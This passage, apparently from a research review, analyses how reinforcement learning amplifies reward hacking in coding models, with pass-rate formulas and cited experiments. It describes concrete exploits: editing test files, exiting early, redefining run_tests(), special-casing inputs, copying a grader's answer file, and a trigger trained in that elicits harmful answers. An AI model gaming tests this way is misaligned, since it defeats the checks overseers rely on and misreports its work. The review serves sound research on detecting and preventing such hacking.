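Qwen3 models aren't generally resistant to hacking either. Deng and colleagues saw hacking become the dominant behavior in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B learns to overwrite the tests. One difference is that each of Deng and colleagues' runs had a single loophole open, and one exploit could work on many problems. With 26 exploit types across 750 problems, an average exploit works on about 29 of them, so the model has far fewer chances to repeat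 a lucky success.

#### A measured starting rate

EleutherAI later estimated that GPT-OSS 20B exploited djinn problems in 2.9 of every 10,000 attempts after a single fine-tuning step, when the model had barely changed. The estimate is based on only two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, so the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher. At the estimated rate, a run of 256,000 responses would contain about 74 exploits. The problem descriptions contained hints, so this is not the rate for ordinary coding prompts.

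Four exploit types didn't appear in the first three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that the researchers sampled. The model made roughly 4,000 attempts at those problems per checkpoint. By the 3/n rule, zero exploits in 4,000 attempts is compatible with a rate as high as 7 or 8 in 10,000, which is higher than the measured average for all types. The more complicated exploits may be rarer, but the early samples are too small to show it.

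The researchers also searched the reasoning before each successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits had none of these words. At a later checkpoint, where exploits were much more frequent, the share fell to 16.7% of 192. A word search is a crude test of intent, but the results suggest that many early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploiting code. The shift towards deliberate exploits happened during fine-tuning on exploit examples, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

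EleutherAI tried to estimate a tiny hack rate without sampling hundreds of thousands of responses. It started the model off with a few words of reasoning that tend to lead to exploits, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The supplied reasoning was about exploiting the grader, but most early exploits came about without such reasoning, so the method missed them. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploit types would later become common, but the test mostly required telling a model trained on exploits apart from models trained on other material.

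### Can earlier training act as a brake?

If 190 bad examples can prepare a model to hack, training it against hacking beforehand might make it less likely to hack. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* by training GPT-OSS 20B to follow a written constitution with five rules, one of which forbids gaming an evaluation and names test suites as an example. The training used synthetic documents about the rules, then example answers that followed them, and finally 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a language model judged whether answers obeyed the constitution. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that even documents without demonstrations can shift a model's tendency to hack in either direction.

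The researchers then trained the models for 50 steps in hackable coding environments built by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt. They measured hacking on held-out tasks from ImpossibleBench, which a model can pass only by hacking. On the LiveCodeBench version, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on a constitution also learned to hack. One reached 52%, and another, whose constitution justified the same rules by appealing to American interests, reached 13%.

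Khursheed and colleagues found that the gap between 52% and 13% was within the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence for giving reasons along with rules. As a control, they trained the same two models on bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, and the hacking rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. For the first model at least, the rise to 52% came from hackable rewards rather than from coding practice in general.

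Training on constitutions restrained models more in other settings. In a separate experiment that rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems, the original model gave harmful answers 82% of the time after 60 steps, compared with 60% for the constitution-trained models. By 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. On a set of mostly non-coding tasks, the constitution-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original, even after training in the hackable environments.

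The rule against gaming evaluations did little in the coding environments, perhaps because the constitution training used single-turn questions, while the coding tasks took many steps and involved tools. Before any training in the hackable environments, the constitution-trained models hacked about as often as the original model on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing bugs in real repositories. The rule may therefore have changed how the models talked about gaming evaluations without making hacks much rarer in the coding attempts that GRPO would sample. Adding questions about the constitution to the coding runs, at about a quarter of the sampled text, didn't reduce hacking on ImpossibleBench either.

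Even if earlier training does lower the starting hacking rate, it may only delay hacking. The hackable training consisted of 16,000 attempts, so if earlier training had cut the rate from 1% to 0.1%, the policy would still have produced about 16 rewarded hacks. The study covers a single model, with one constitution-training run per constitution. Every coding environment was hackable, so the delay might be longer in training with fewer loopholes.

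### Does reinforcement learning create hacks or amplify them?

One view is that reinforcement learning creates hacking, because the pressure to earn reward leads a model to tricks it would not otherwise use. The other is that it amplifies habits the model learned in earlier training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives a general argument for the second view, based on reasoning tasks. There are so many possible responses that the base model's habits constrain most of what is sampled in training. Responses that stray far from those habits are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so the trained policy produces responses the base model could already write.

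That argument doesn't imply that anyone planted test hacks. A function that returns True and a line that ends a process are both ordinary Python, so a model that has read large amounts of code can write either without having seen an example of cheating. If many early exploits are accidents, as EleutherAI's word search suggests, the starting probability may also come partly from bad code. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* likewise describes models that came across some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more.

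The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so in a strict sense reinforcement learning rarely creates a response from nothing. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore distinguishes between responses that are possible in principle and those likely enough to appear in a realistic sample. If training raises a hack's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10, it has amplified a response the model could already produce, but to a user of the model the hack would seem newly created.

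In an extreme case, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS 20B for answering harmful requests if the user first claimed to be one of its graders. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests with this claim. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them. The researchers describe the trigger as having no foothold in the original model, but zero out of 313 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, and at that rate GRPO would sample enough harmful answers to reinforce.

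Countdown-Code gives each view some support. Two models learned to hack through reinforcement learning without any extra fine-tuning by the researchers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the same reinforcement learning led to hacking only when the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples of hacking, so such examples can decide the outcome. All eight models had already gone through their developers' pretraining and instruction training on data that the researchers could not inspect, so the experiment can't show whether the two that hacked without this extra fine-tuning had seen hacks before.

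Amplification is the better description of what GRPO does, as long as readers don't take it to mean that someone taught the model to cheat. To find out how much earlier exposure to hacks matters, researchers would have to control the pretraining data, as Zhao and colleagues did for solution formats. They could pretrain matched models with and without examples of test hacks, then train both on the same hackable problems.

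## Task difficulty, test strength and how often each approach passes

The starting hack rate measures how often a model attempts hacks before training, whether or not the hacks pass. Whether training makes hacks more common depends on how often they pass compared with honest attempts at the same problem.

In the group of eight leap-year programs, one genuine fix and two hacks passed, each with an advantage of +1.29. The other five programs failed, with about −0.77 each. If all five were honest attempts with bugs, the two hacks have a combined advantage of +2.58 and the six honest attempts have −2.58, so a network that treats each approach as a unit shifts towards hacking. If the five were botched hacks, the seven hack attempts have a combined advantage of −1.29 and the single honest attempt has +1.29, so the network shifts towards honest programming, even though the same three programs passed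 with the same rewards.

### The pass-rate formula

Suppose the policy attempts a hack with probability h and makes an honest attempt otherwise. Hack attempts pass at rate rH and honest attempts at rate rG. The expected test reward is

J = h × rH + (1 − h) × rG

If the policy stores this choice as a single logit, θ, then h changes with θ at the rate h(1 − h), and the gradient is

dJ/dθ = h(1 − h)(rH − rG)

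Whether the hack rate h rises or falls depends only on which approach passes more often. The starting hack rate affects only the speed of the change, because the factor h(1 − h) is largest at h = 0.5 and close to zero when either approach is rare. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much hard problems count, but not the direction of the change on any one problem.

In this example, 10% of a policy's attempts are hacks at the start. On a hard problem with a weak grader, hacks might pass 95% of the time and honest attempts 20%. The gradient is then 0.09 × 0.75 ≈ 0.068, so hacking increases. On an easier problem with a better grader, hacks might pass 60% of the time and honest attempts 95%. The gradient is then 0.09 × (−0.35) ≈ −0.032, so hacking decreases. The table shows how hacking changes in both cases under plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 and fixed pass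 rates.

| Updates | Hack attempts if hacks pass 95% and honest attempts 20% | Hack attempts if hacks pass 60% and honest attempts 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 21% | 8% |
| 20 | 58% | 6% |
| 50 | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

The decline in the last column is slow because a policy that rarely hacks has few failed hacks to learn from. The policy keeps hacking at a low rate, and that rate could rise again if it encounters problems where the hack passes more reliably. Growth also takes longer from a lower starting rate. In the first case, a policy that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%.

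This seems to conflict with the earlier result that the more frequent passing solution tends to win, but the two calculations treat failures differently. The earlier one spread failures over so many unrelated programs that they barely affected any logit, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the passes. Here, a failed honest attempt counts against honest attempts in general. A real network probably does some of both. When the two approaches pass equally often, the formula favors neither, and the feedback from sampling frequency determines which one wins. A mixture of the two effects would fit Zhao and colleagues' runs, in which the most accurate format usually won, but not always.

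The pass rates also change during training. Honest attempts usually improve, so a problem can move from the first case towards the second. But the policy practises honest programming only through honest attempts, and when 95% of attempts are hacks, only one response in 20 provides that practice. If hacking spreads early, it can therefore keep honest attempts from improving enough to compete.

A harder problem can raise the share of passing solutions that are hacks, even if the policy attempts hacks just as often. Suppose 5% of attempts are hacks. If hacks and honest attempts both pass 90% of the time, 5% of passing solutions are hacks. If hacks still pass 90% of the time but honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, 32% are. Khalifa and colleagues count hacks among passing solutions rather than all responses, because otherwise a model that fails every test would appear to have a hacking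 rate of zero without having given any evidence that it resists hacks.

### When correct code can't pass

If the tests contradict the task, honest attempts never pass, so rG is zero and only hacks can earn the reward. The gradient is then h(1 − h) × rH, which is positive as long as some hacks pass. The pass rate on such a task is h × rH, so the true rate of hack attempts is at least that high.

Zhong and colleagues measured this pass rate in ImpossibleBench, using two versions of altered tests. The one-off version has a single wrong expected value, and the conflicting version has an extra assertion that contradicts an existing one. The models could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures.

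GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to how often current models cheat.

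Even a cheating rate of 2.9% would matter in training, because about 21% of groups of eight would contain at least one passing hack. The honest attempts in those groups would all fail, so a lone hack would get a large advantage of 2.65.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% under another. The strict prompt told the model to stop and report flawed tests. The looser ones told it to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, and one also told it to pass them all. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. A strict prompt helped less on the SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version from 66% to 54%. The instructions in a training prompt could therefore greatly change how many hacks there are to reinforce.

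Khursheed and colleagues later found that the benchmark's own changes had broken the test file in 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones, for example by leaving code that doesn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked each task by confirming that the original fix and an empty change both failed the tests, but both also fail when the test file is broken. A model can't pass a broken test file by special-casing inputs, so the published rates may be somewhat too low.

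#### Wrong tests in ordinary training data

A test suite can accidentally reject correct code if some of its expected outputs are wrong. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained coding models entirely on synthetic problems and tests. They ran several candidate programs on each test and took the majority answer as the expected output. On 500 problems with known answers, 5.27% of these outputs were wrong when eight programs voted.

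Under a pass/fail reward, one wrong expected output in the tests fails every correct program. If errors were independent, only about a third of problems with 20 tests would have none. In practice, errors probably cluster on a minority of problems. When people checked 150 of the synthetic fine-tuning tasks, 12.7% had wrong test outputs. Nearly all of those errors came from a single fault that left the expected output empty, and Wu and colleagues added a filter for it. They had already discarded about 36.9% of their tasks because GPT-5 failed every test, which they took as a sign that the task was ambiguous or incomplete.

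A test that expects a wrong answer favours hacking only if a hack can pass it. A program that exits early still can, and so can one that special-cases inputs when the model has seen the wrong answer it needs to return. If the tests are hidden and the grader is secure, hacks and correct solutions both fail, and the problem produces no update.

A small share of broken problems could make the reward favour hacking across a whole training set. Suppose hacks pass half the time on every problem, while honest attempts pass 60% of the time on sound problems and never on broken ones. If the model has the same tendency to hack on every problem, the plain formula favours hacking once more than a sixth of the problems are broken.

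### When hacks rarely pass

Stronger tests can lower rH by catching hacks that imitate a solution. For example, adding hidden tests for the years 1900 and 2028 to the leap-year task would make the special-cased solution fail. The honest but buggy solution that doesn't handle century years would also fail, so rG would fall too. The early exit would still pass because it attacks the grader, and preventing hacks of that kind requires a better grader.

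In X-Coder, responses with a hacking pattern passed far less often than the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected 700 responses from a model they had trained with reinforcement learning, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty contained a hacking pattern. Of these, 56 hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four printed a constant or a similarly crude guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm. Of the other 640 responses, 565 (88%) passed.

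Taken at face value, rH − rG is about −0.87, which would strongly discourage hacking, but the exact gap is uncertain. The model may have hard-coded answers mainly on problems it couldn't solve, and honest attempts at those problems would then have passed far less than 88% of the time. The overall pass rate of 81% is also higher than the 63.4% the paper reports for its 14-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark.

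These responses came from evaluation. In training, the reward was the fraction of tests passed rather than pass/fail, and a response with no code or code that didn't compile got −2. This may help explain why hard-coding persisted. A hard-coded program that passes no tests scores 0, which is the same as a program that attempts a general solution and passes none, and better than no program. It scores more if the training tests include any of the sample cases.

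Hiding the tests also worked in ImpossibleBench, reducing successful cheating to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to cope with unexpected tests. However, models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, probably because they could no longer check their work. Hiding the tests therefore lowered both rH and rG in the formula. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and prevented edits to the test files, but models could still special-case the inputs they saw. Held-out tests, which don't enter the reward, can help measure hacking but don't change either pass rate.

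### Do models attempt more hacks on harder tasks?

Difficulty lowers rG almost by definition. It may also raise h, if models turn to hacks when an honest solution looks unlikely to work. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations that count hacks by finished models without training them further. Each evaluation estimates h for one policy on one set of tasks. If h is higher on hard tasks, training on similar tasks would sample more hacks. Whether training would reinforce them depends on pass rates under the training grader, which these evaluations don't measure.

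Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, all of which could be solved honestly. One job was to extract matching identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. Thaman recorded exploits from the activity logs, separately from whether the final answer was correct, so the results are closer to h than to the hack share.

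Each task also had a hard variant with up to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and misleading files, but the same available exploits. On the hard variants, the median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits once honest solutions become complex enough.

But longer runs also offer more chances to exploit something. The last column below is our estimate, not a published result. It gives the exploit rate we would expect on hard tasks if every tool call had the same chance of an exploit and runs lengthened from 12 to 23 calls.

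| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Expected from longer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

Longer runs could explain the whole increase for the models that exploit most. For the models that rarely exploit standard tasks, the increase is larger than run length predicts, so difficulty may have a separate effect on them, though their rates are the least certain. Thaman ran ten instances of six steps each per task family, which gives 60 observations. The smallest rate above zero should therefore be 1.7%, but the reported rates for single families go as low as 0.3%, so the small percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

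Thaman also compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, exploited 0.6% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, exploited 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four task families. This is consistent with reinforcement learning having rewarded exploits, but Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' entire post-training differed. Supervised fine-tuning may instead have made V3 less likely to exploit tasks, while reinforcement learning did not make R1-Zero more likely to. Testing the shared base model on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

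*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty more directly, using text games. Five finished models had access to a simulated file system containing the game's solution and its source code, which had an exploitable bug. Each game had five difficulty levels. Wordle, in which players guess a hidden five-letter word, allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. The Tower of Hanoi had three to seven disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle was scrambled with 5 to 50 random moves.

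The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. Longer runs are a less likely explanation here, at least for Wordle, where the hard version allows fewer guesses. In one hard game, a model read the source code, noticed that the program filled in missing letters from the secret word, and planned to submit a one-letter guess. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so a measured hack rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The hack count also included any model that opened the solution file, even out of curiosity.

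*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for eight finished models on 20 coding tasks. More models tended to attempt hacks on tasks with a larger spread of rewards, which the study uses as a sign of difficulty. This measure is imperfect because the spread is also small on a task that every run fails.

Harder tasks don't always produce more hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Judges classified 82.5% of submissions as hacks on a task where the same entities appeared in more than one part of the data, but only 16.3% on a classification task described as having no signal. If difficulty alone drove hacking, the second task should have had one of the highest rates, because there was nothing to learn. Perhaps its shortcut was harder to notice.

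Absolute hacking rates also differ widely between benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked in 76.1% of cases on *BAITBENCH*, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had no recorded exploits on Thaman's standard tasks. Neither figure gives the value of h for a training run with different tasks.

### Does a harder hack protect training?

Roth and colleagues also made the hack itself more difficult. The levels ranged from a prompt that told the model where to find the Wordle solution to a setup where the solution file was encrypted and hidden among many others. They ran each level 30 times, and the hack rate fell as the solution became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked every time when told the location and never at any other level.

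Models can find an exploit and still lose. Reading the solution file reliably helped models win, but exploiting bugs in the source code had mixed results. During training, a policy may therefore try a difficult hack less often and pass less often when it does.

But these models had no opportunity to improve at the hack. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. They mainly used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. In one condition, the prompt stated the answer directly. In three others, the model had to calculate it in one, two or three steps, so 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3.

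With the direct hint, the reward was close to its maximum within a few training steps. Each added calculation step delayed the rise, but all four runs ended near a reward of 1.0. The likely explanation, in terms of the formula, is that a complicated hint lowers rH at first because the model sometimes miscalculates, and rH then rises because training rewards the correct calculations. In a related experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained model failed when the researchers removed or changed the hint, which confirms that it relied on the hint instead of solving the problems.

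Wang and colleagues also trained models on coding problems with a far easier loophole: any program containing the word "else" earned full reward, so rH was at or near 1 on every problem, however hard. The 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped writing reasoning before its answer.

A few lines of arithmetic caused the delay in the mathematics runs, and many exploits of a real grader are much harder than that. Some difficult hacks may never take over, because rH can't rise through practice if the hack is so hard that the policy never samples a success. EleutherAI's runs, with their disguised hints and very slow learning, may have been closer to that situation.

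## How reinforcement on one problem spreads to others

A training run that goes through 4,000 problems four times, sampling 16 responses per problem each time, produces 64 responses to any one problem and 255,936 to the others. The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so most of the change in its behaviour on one problem comes from rewards on the others. How far a passing solution spreads therefore depends on how much of it can be reused on other problems.

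### What hacks share and what fixes share

The early exit from the leap-year example works unchanged on every problem with the same grader, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on all of them. *Steering RL Training* describes a coding environment with a similar hack. The prompt mentions that the grader will call a function named `run_tests()`, and a solution that defines its own `run_tests()` can pass any problem.

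The rule about century years, by contrast, does not help with sorting. But almost every genuine fix requires the policy to follow the specification, handle edge cases and produce code that runs. Rewarding a fix on one problem strengthens these general coding skills and raises the pass rate of genuine attempts on other problems.

Many hacks work on some problems but not all. Special-casing the inputs, for example, works only where the model can see the tests. Suppose a policy tries a hack equally often on every problem, the hack passes on a fraction u of them, and the policy's overall pass rate is V on each. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the hack's advantage is 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. Its average advantage is

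u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A hack that works on 30% of problems has an average advantage of +0.10 when the policy passes 20% of the time, and −0.30 when the policy passes 60% of the time. This is the same pass-rate comparison as before, with u as the hack's pass rate over the whole problem set. However, it now depends on shared parameters, because a failure on one problem has to count against the hack on another. As the policy's pass rate rises, training can go from reinforcing a hack to suppressing it, without any change to the tests.

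### The same wrong answer on one problem or on all of them

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. They gave it 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the total number of accepted errors fixed.

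Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 44% of the time, and its hack share averaged 12.8% across problems. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced the average hack share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the average hack share ended at 16.0% and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

The researchers then gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that a reward on one problem could not affect another. The hack share was no longer related to the number of problems sharing a wrong answer. Even when the same wrong answer passed on every problem, the copies' hack share fell by 9 percentage points. This is good evidence that shared parameters caused the difference.

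Li and colleagues also used the cosine between gradients to measure how similar the updates for different problems were. A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.29 for the wrong answer that passed on every problem and 0.03 for correct answers. If the gradients for all 64 problems are equally large, the other 63 together contribute about 18 times as much as the problem itself to reinforcing that wrong answer, but only about twice as much to reinforcing a correct one.

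The size of the effect depended on the optimizer and the learning rate. The 16.0% average comes from ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, and the median was below the starting hack share. At three times the learning rate, the universal hack's share rose by 60 points on average and rose in all ten runs. With GRPO and groups of eight, the hack share fell by 10 points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all 64 problems shared one. The hack share switched from falling to rising when about 27% of the problems shared a wrong answer. At the two highest learning rates with the Adam optimizer, training amplified even the hacks that worked on a single problem. The more widely accepted hacks still did better at every learning rate at which training converged.

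#### Where the model tries the hack

A hack that fails on most problems loses probability only if the policy tries it on those problems. In the main experiment, the starting model gave each wrong answer mostly on problems whose tests accepted it, so it produced few failures to learn from. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a starting model that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem. The shared network then suppressed this answer more than a policy with separate parameters for each problem did, even when the tests for half the problems accepted it.

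By the same reasoning, a coding model that edits the test file only after checking that it has permission would seldom be penalized for trying. A model that tries the edit on every problem would often fail when the tests are protected, and those failures would also discourage the edit on problems with unprotected tests.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted both kinds of error. One repair removed the wrong answer that passed on every problem, and the other removed the same number of errors that each passed on only one problem. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, and the gap was 38 percentage points at a higher learning rate. The number of errors the verifier accepted would not have predicted this difference, because it was the same after either repair.

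They suggest that whether a hack works on every problem may explain why Khalifa and colleagues saw hacking grow and Zhang did not. Editing the test file works on every puzzle, while the errors in Zhang's leaky test suites were specific to each task. They have not tested this explanation on the models from those studies. In their own experiment, a shared hack was one identical two-digit string, whereas two special-cased programs can use the same method and share almost no text.

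### The growth condition

Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition for when the hack share rises. They divide all responses, across all problems, into fixes (G), hacks (H) and rejected responses (N). Let p be the overall pass rate and q the hack share. For each group, let s be the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the logarithm of the group's total probability. The derivation has four steps:

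1. Track the log-odds of a hack against a fix, z = log(P(H) / P(G)). The hack share rises exactly when z rises.
2. The log-odds change by the difference between the two groups' directions, s_H − s_G, multiplied (as a dot product) by the update.
3. The update moves towards the passing responses and away from the rejected ones. It equals p(1 − p) × [(1 − q)s_G + q s_H − s_N].
4. The passing part, (1 − q)s_G + q s_H, is the same as s_G + q(s_H − s_G). Substituting this into step 2 gives

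dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The factor p(1 − p) is positive as long as the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so the hack share rises if and only if the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term, q‖s_H − s_G‖², hack bias. Here q is the share of the update that hacks supply, which was two thirds in the group of leap-year programs. The term is a share multiplied by a squared length, so it can never be negative. If the directions stay the same, it is twice as large at a hack share of 60% as at 30%, so hacking can make further hacking more likely.

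The first term, (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N), is correctness-to-hack leakage. It measures whether an update that favours fixes over rejected programs also favours hacks over fixes. We usually expect it to be negative because learning to write a correct parser, for example, makes correct parsers more likely and has little effect on how likely early exits are. General coding skill makes the term more negative, because the same update also makes fixes to other problems more likely.

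Leakage can be positive when a habit that makes fixes more likely is even more useful for hacking. Suppose a policy learns to read the test file before writing code. This helps it match the expected output format, so more of its honest programs pass. But reading the tests helps even more with special-casing, which needs only the tested inputs and their answers. Rewarding fixes could then raise the hack share.

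#### How sharing moves the threshold

The simplest case is a single problem with one fix, one hack and one failing response, each with its own logit. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hack share rises if it is already above 50%. This is the earlier rule that the more frequent passing solution tends to gain share.

This calculation, which is not in the paper, extends the case to 100 problems with the same starting probabilities. A single parameter controls the hack on all of them. Each fix depends partly on a parameter for its own problem and partly on a shared parameter for coding skill. Let c be the cosine between the directions for fixes to two different problems. The hack share rises if it is above k/(1 + k), where k = c + (1 − c)/100.

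| Overlap between fixes to different problems (c) | Hack share above which hacking grows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 1 | 50% |

If fixes have nothing in common, a universal hack can grow from just over 1% of passing solutions. If rewarding one fix helps all the others equally, the hack must start as a majority of passing solutions to grow. Li and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.03 for multiplication answers, which would put the threshold near 4%. Python programs probably have much more in common, and measuring the overlap in a real coding model would show how much this raises the threshold.

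The table assumes that failing programs resemble neither fixes nor hacks. If most failures are honest attempts with bugs, s_N moves closer to s_G and leakage shrinks towards zero. If the network can't distinguish a fix from a failed honest attempt, leakage is zero and the hack share rises from any starting point. The pass-rate formula gives the same result for a hack that always passes.

### Three starting hack shares

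Moya and colleagues first tested the condition in contextual bandits, tasks where the policy makes one choice per prompt and then receives a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 fixes, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses, and the policy used the same four parameters for every prompt. It passed two thirds of the time at the start. The researchers set the initial hack share to 10%, 30% or 50% and followed the exact gradient of the test reward.

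At the start of these runs, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q, which puts the threshold at a hack share of 25%.

| Initial hack share | Leakage plus hack bias at the start | Probability of a fix during training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 + 2.0 = +1.0 | Falls |

The test reward rose in all three cases. In the middle case, the probability of a fix also rose at first, even though the hack share was already growing. This probability is p(1 − q), where p is the pass rate and q is the hack share, so it rises when the pass rate improves fast enough to outweigh the growing hack share. If the pass rate goes from 67% to 80% while the hack share goes from 30% to 35%, fixes rise from 47% to 52% of all responses. If the pass rate then reaches 90% and the hack share 60%, fixes fall to 36%. Someone who checked correctness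 only early in training would have seen an improvement. Replacing the four-parameter policy with a small neural network produced the same three patterns.

The rejected responses also mattered. Moya and colleagues started three sets of runs with the same pass rate and a 30% hack share, varying only the features of the rejected responses. When the rejected responses lay on the same side as the fixes but further out, leakage was +1, and the probability of a fix rose briefly and then fell. When they lay on the hacks' side, leakage was −3 and the probability of a fix rose throughout. In coding, the first kind of rejected response would be a buggy honest program and the second a botched hack. Two policies with the same pass rate and hack share can therefore move in opposite directions if their failures differ, as in the group of eight leap-year programs.

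### From 30% correct to 2%

The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing digits with pairs of digits and a six-digit input, so the correct output had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint earned the full test reward.

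Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight responses per prompt. They used five random seeds and no KL penalty.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that pass | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct responses | 30.5% | 2.2% |
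| Hack share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs changed in the same direction. With a second fine-tuning mixture, the hack share started at 61.2% and final correctness was 0.5%. Each run sampled only 320 responses, so the policy nearly stopped solving the task after very little training.

The task gave hacking large advantages. Copying works the same way on every prompt and always passes if the model copies accurately, while a correct answer requires six replacements. The researchers had also taught the model to copy the hint, and hacks outnumbered correct answers from the start. That initial majority was enough to predict the outcome, so the experiment doesn't test whether a hack can spread from a small share because it works everywhere. The rule tables also recurred across prompts, so correct answers had much in common too. Starting with a hack share of 10%, as in the bandits, would have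 been a better test of the growth condition.

The condition holds exactly only with a fixed verifier and exact gradient flow, meaning infinitely small steps with no sampling noise. Real training doesn't meet these assumptions. Gradient clipping, a KL penalty and optimizers such as Adam can all change the result. In the bandit experiments, finite steps made little difference, with errors of around 0.01 at the largest learning rate tested. Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects correct answers. If it does, the condition still describes the hack share, but total correctness can change in other ways.

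The result also applies to only one update at a time, because each update changes the directions and the hack share. It describes the average over all problems, so the hack share can rise overall while falling on many individual problems. To calculate the two terms for a real run, researchers would need to know which passing responses are hacks.

### Training without an intended universal hack

One response to the easy spread of universal hacks is to build problems on which no single hack always works. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, tried this with two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, to see what the models would learn if they had to work out a hack for each problem. The training included existing coding environments and several new ones, with no documents or examples that taught the models about the hacks.

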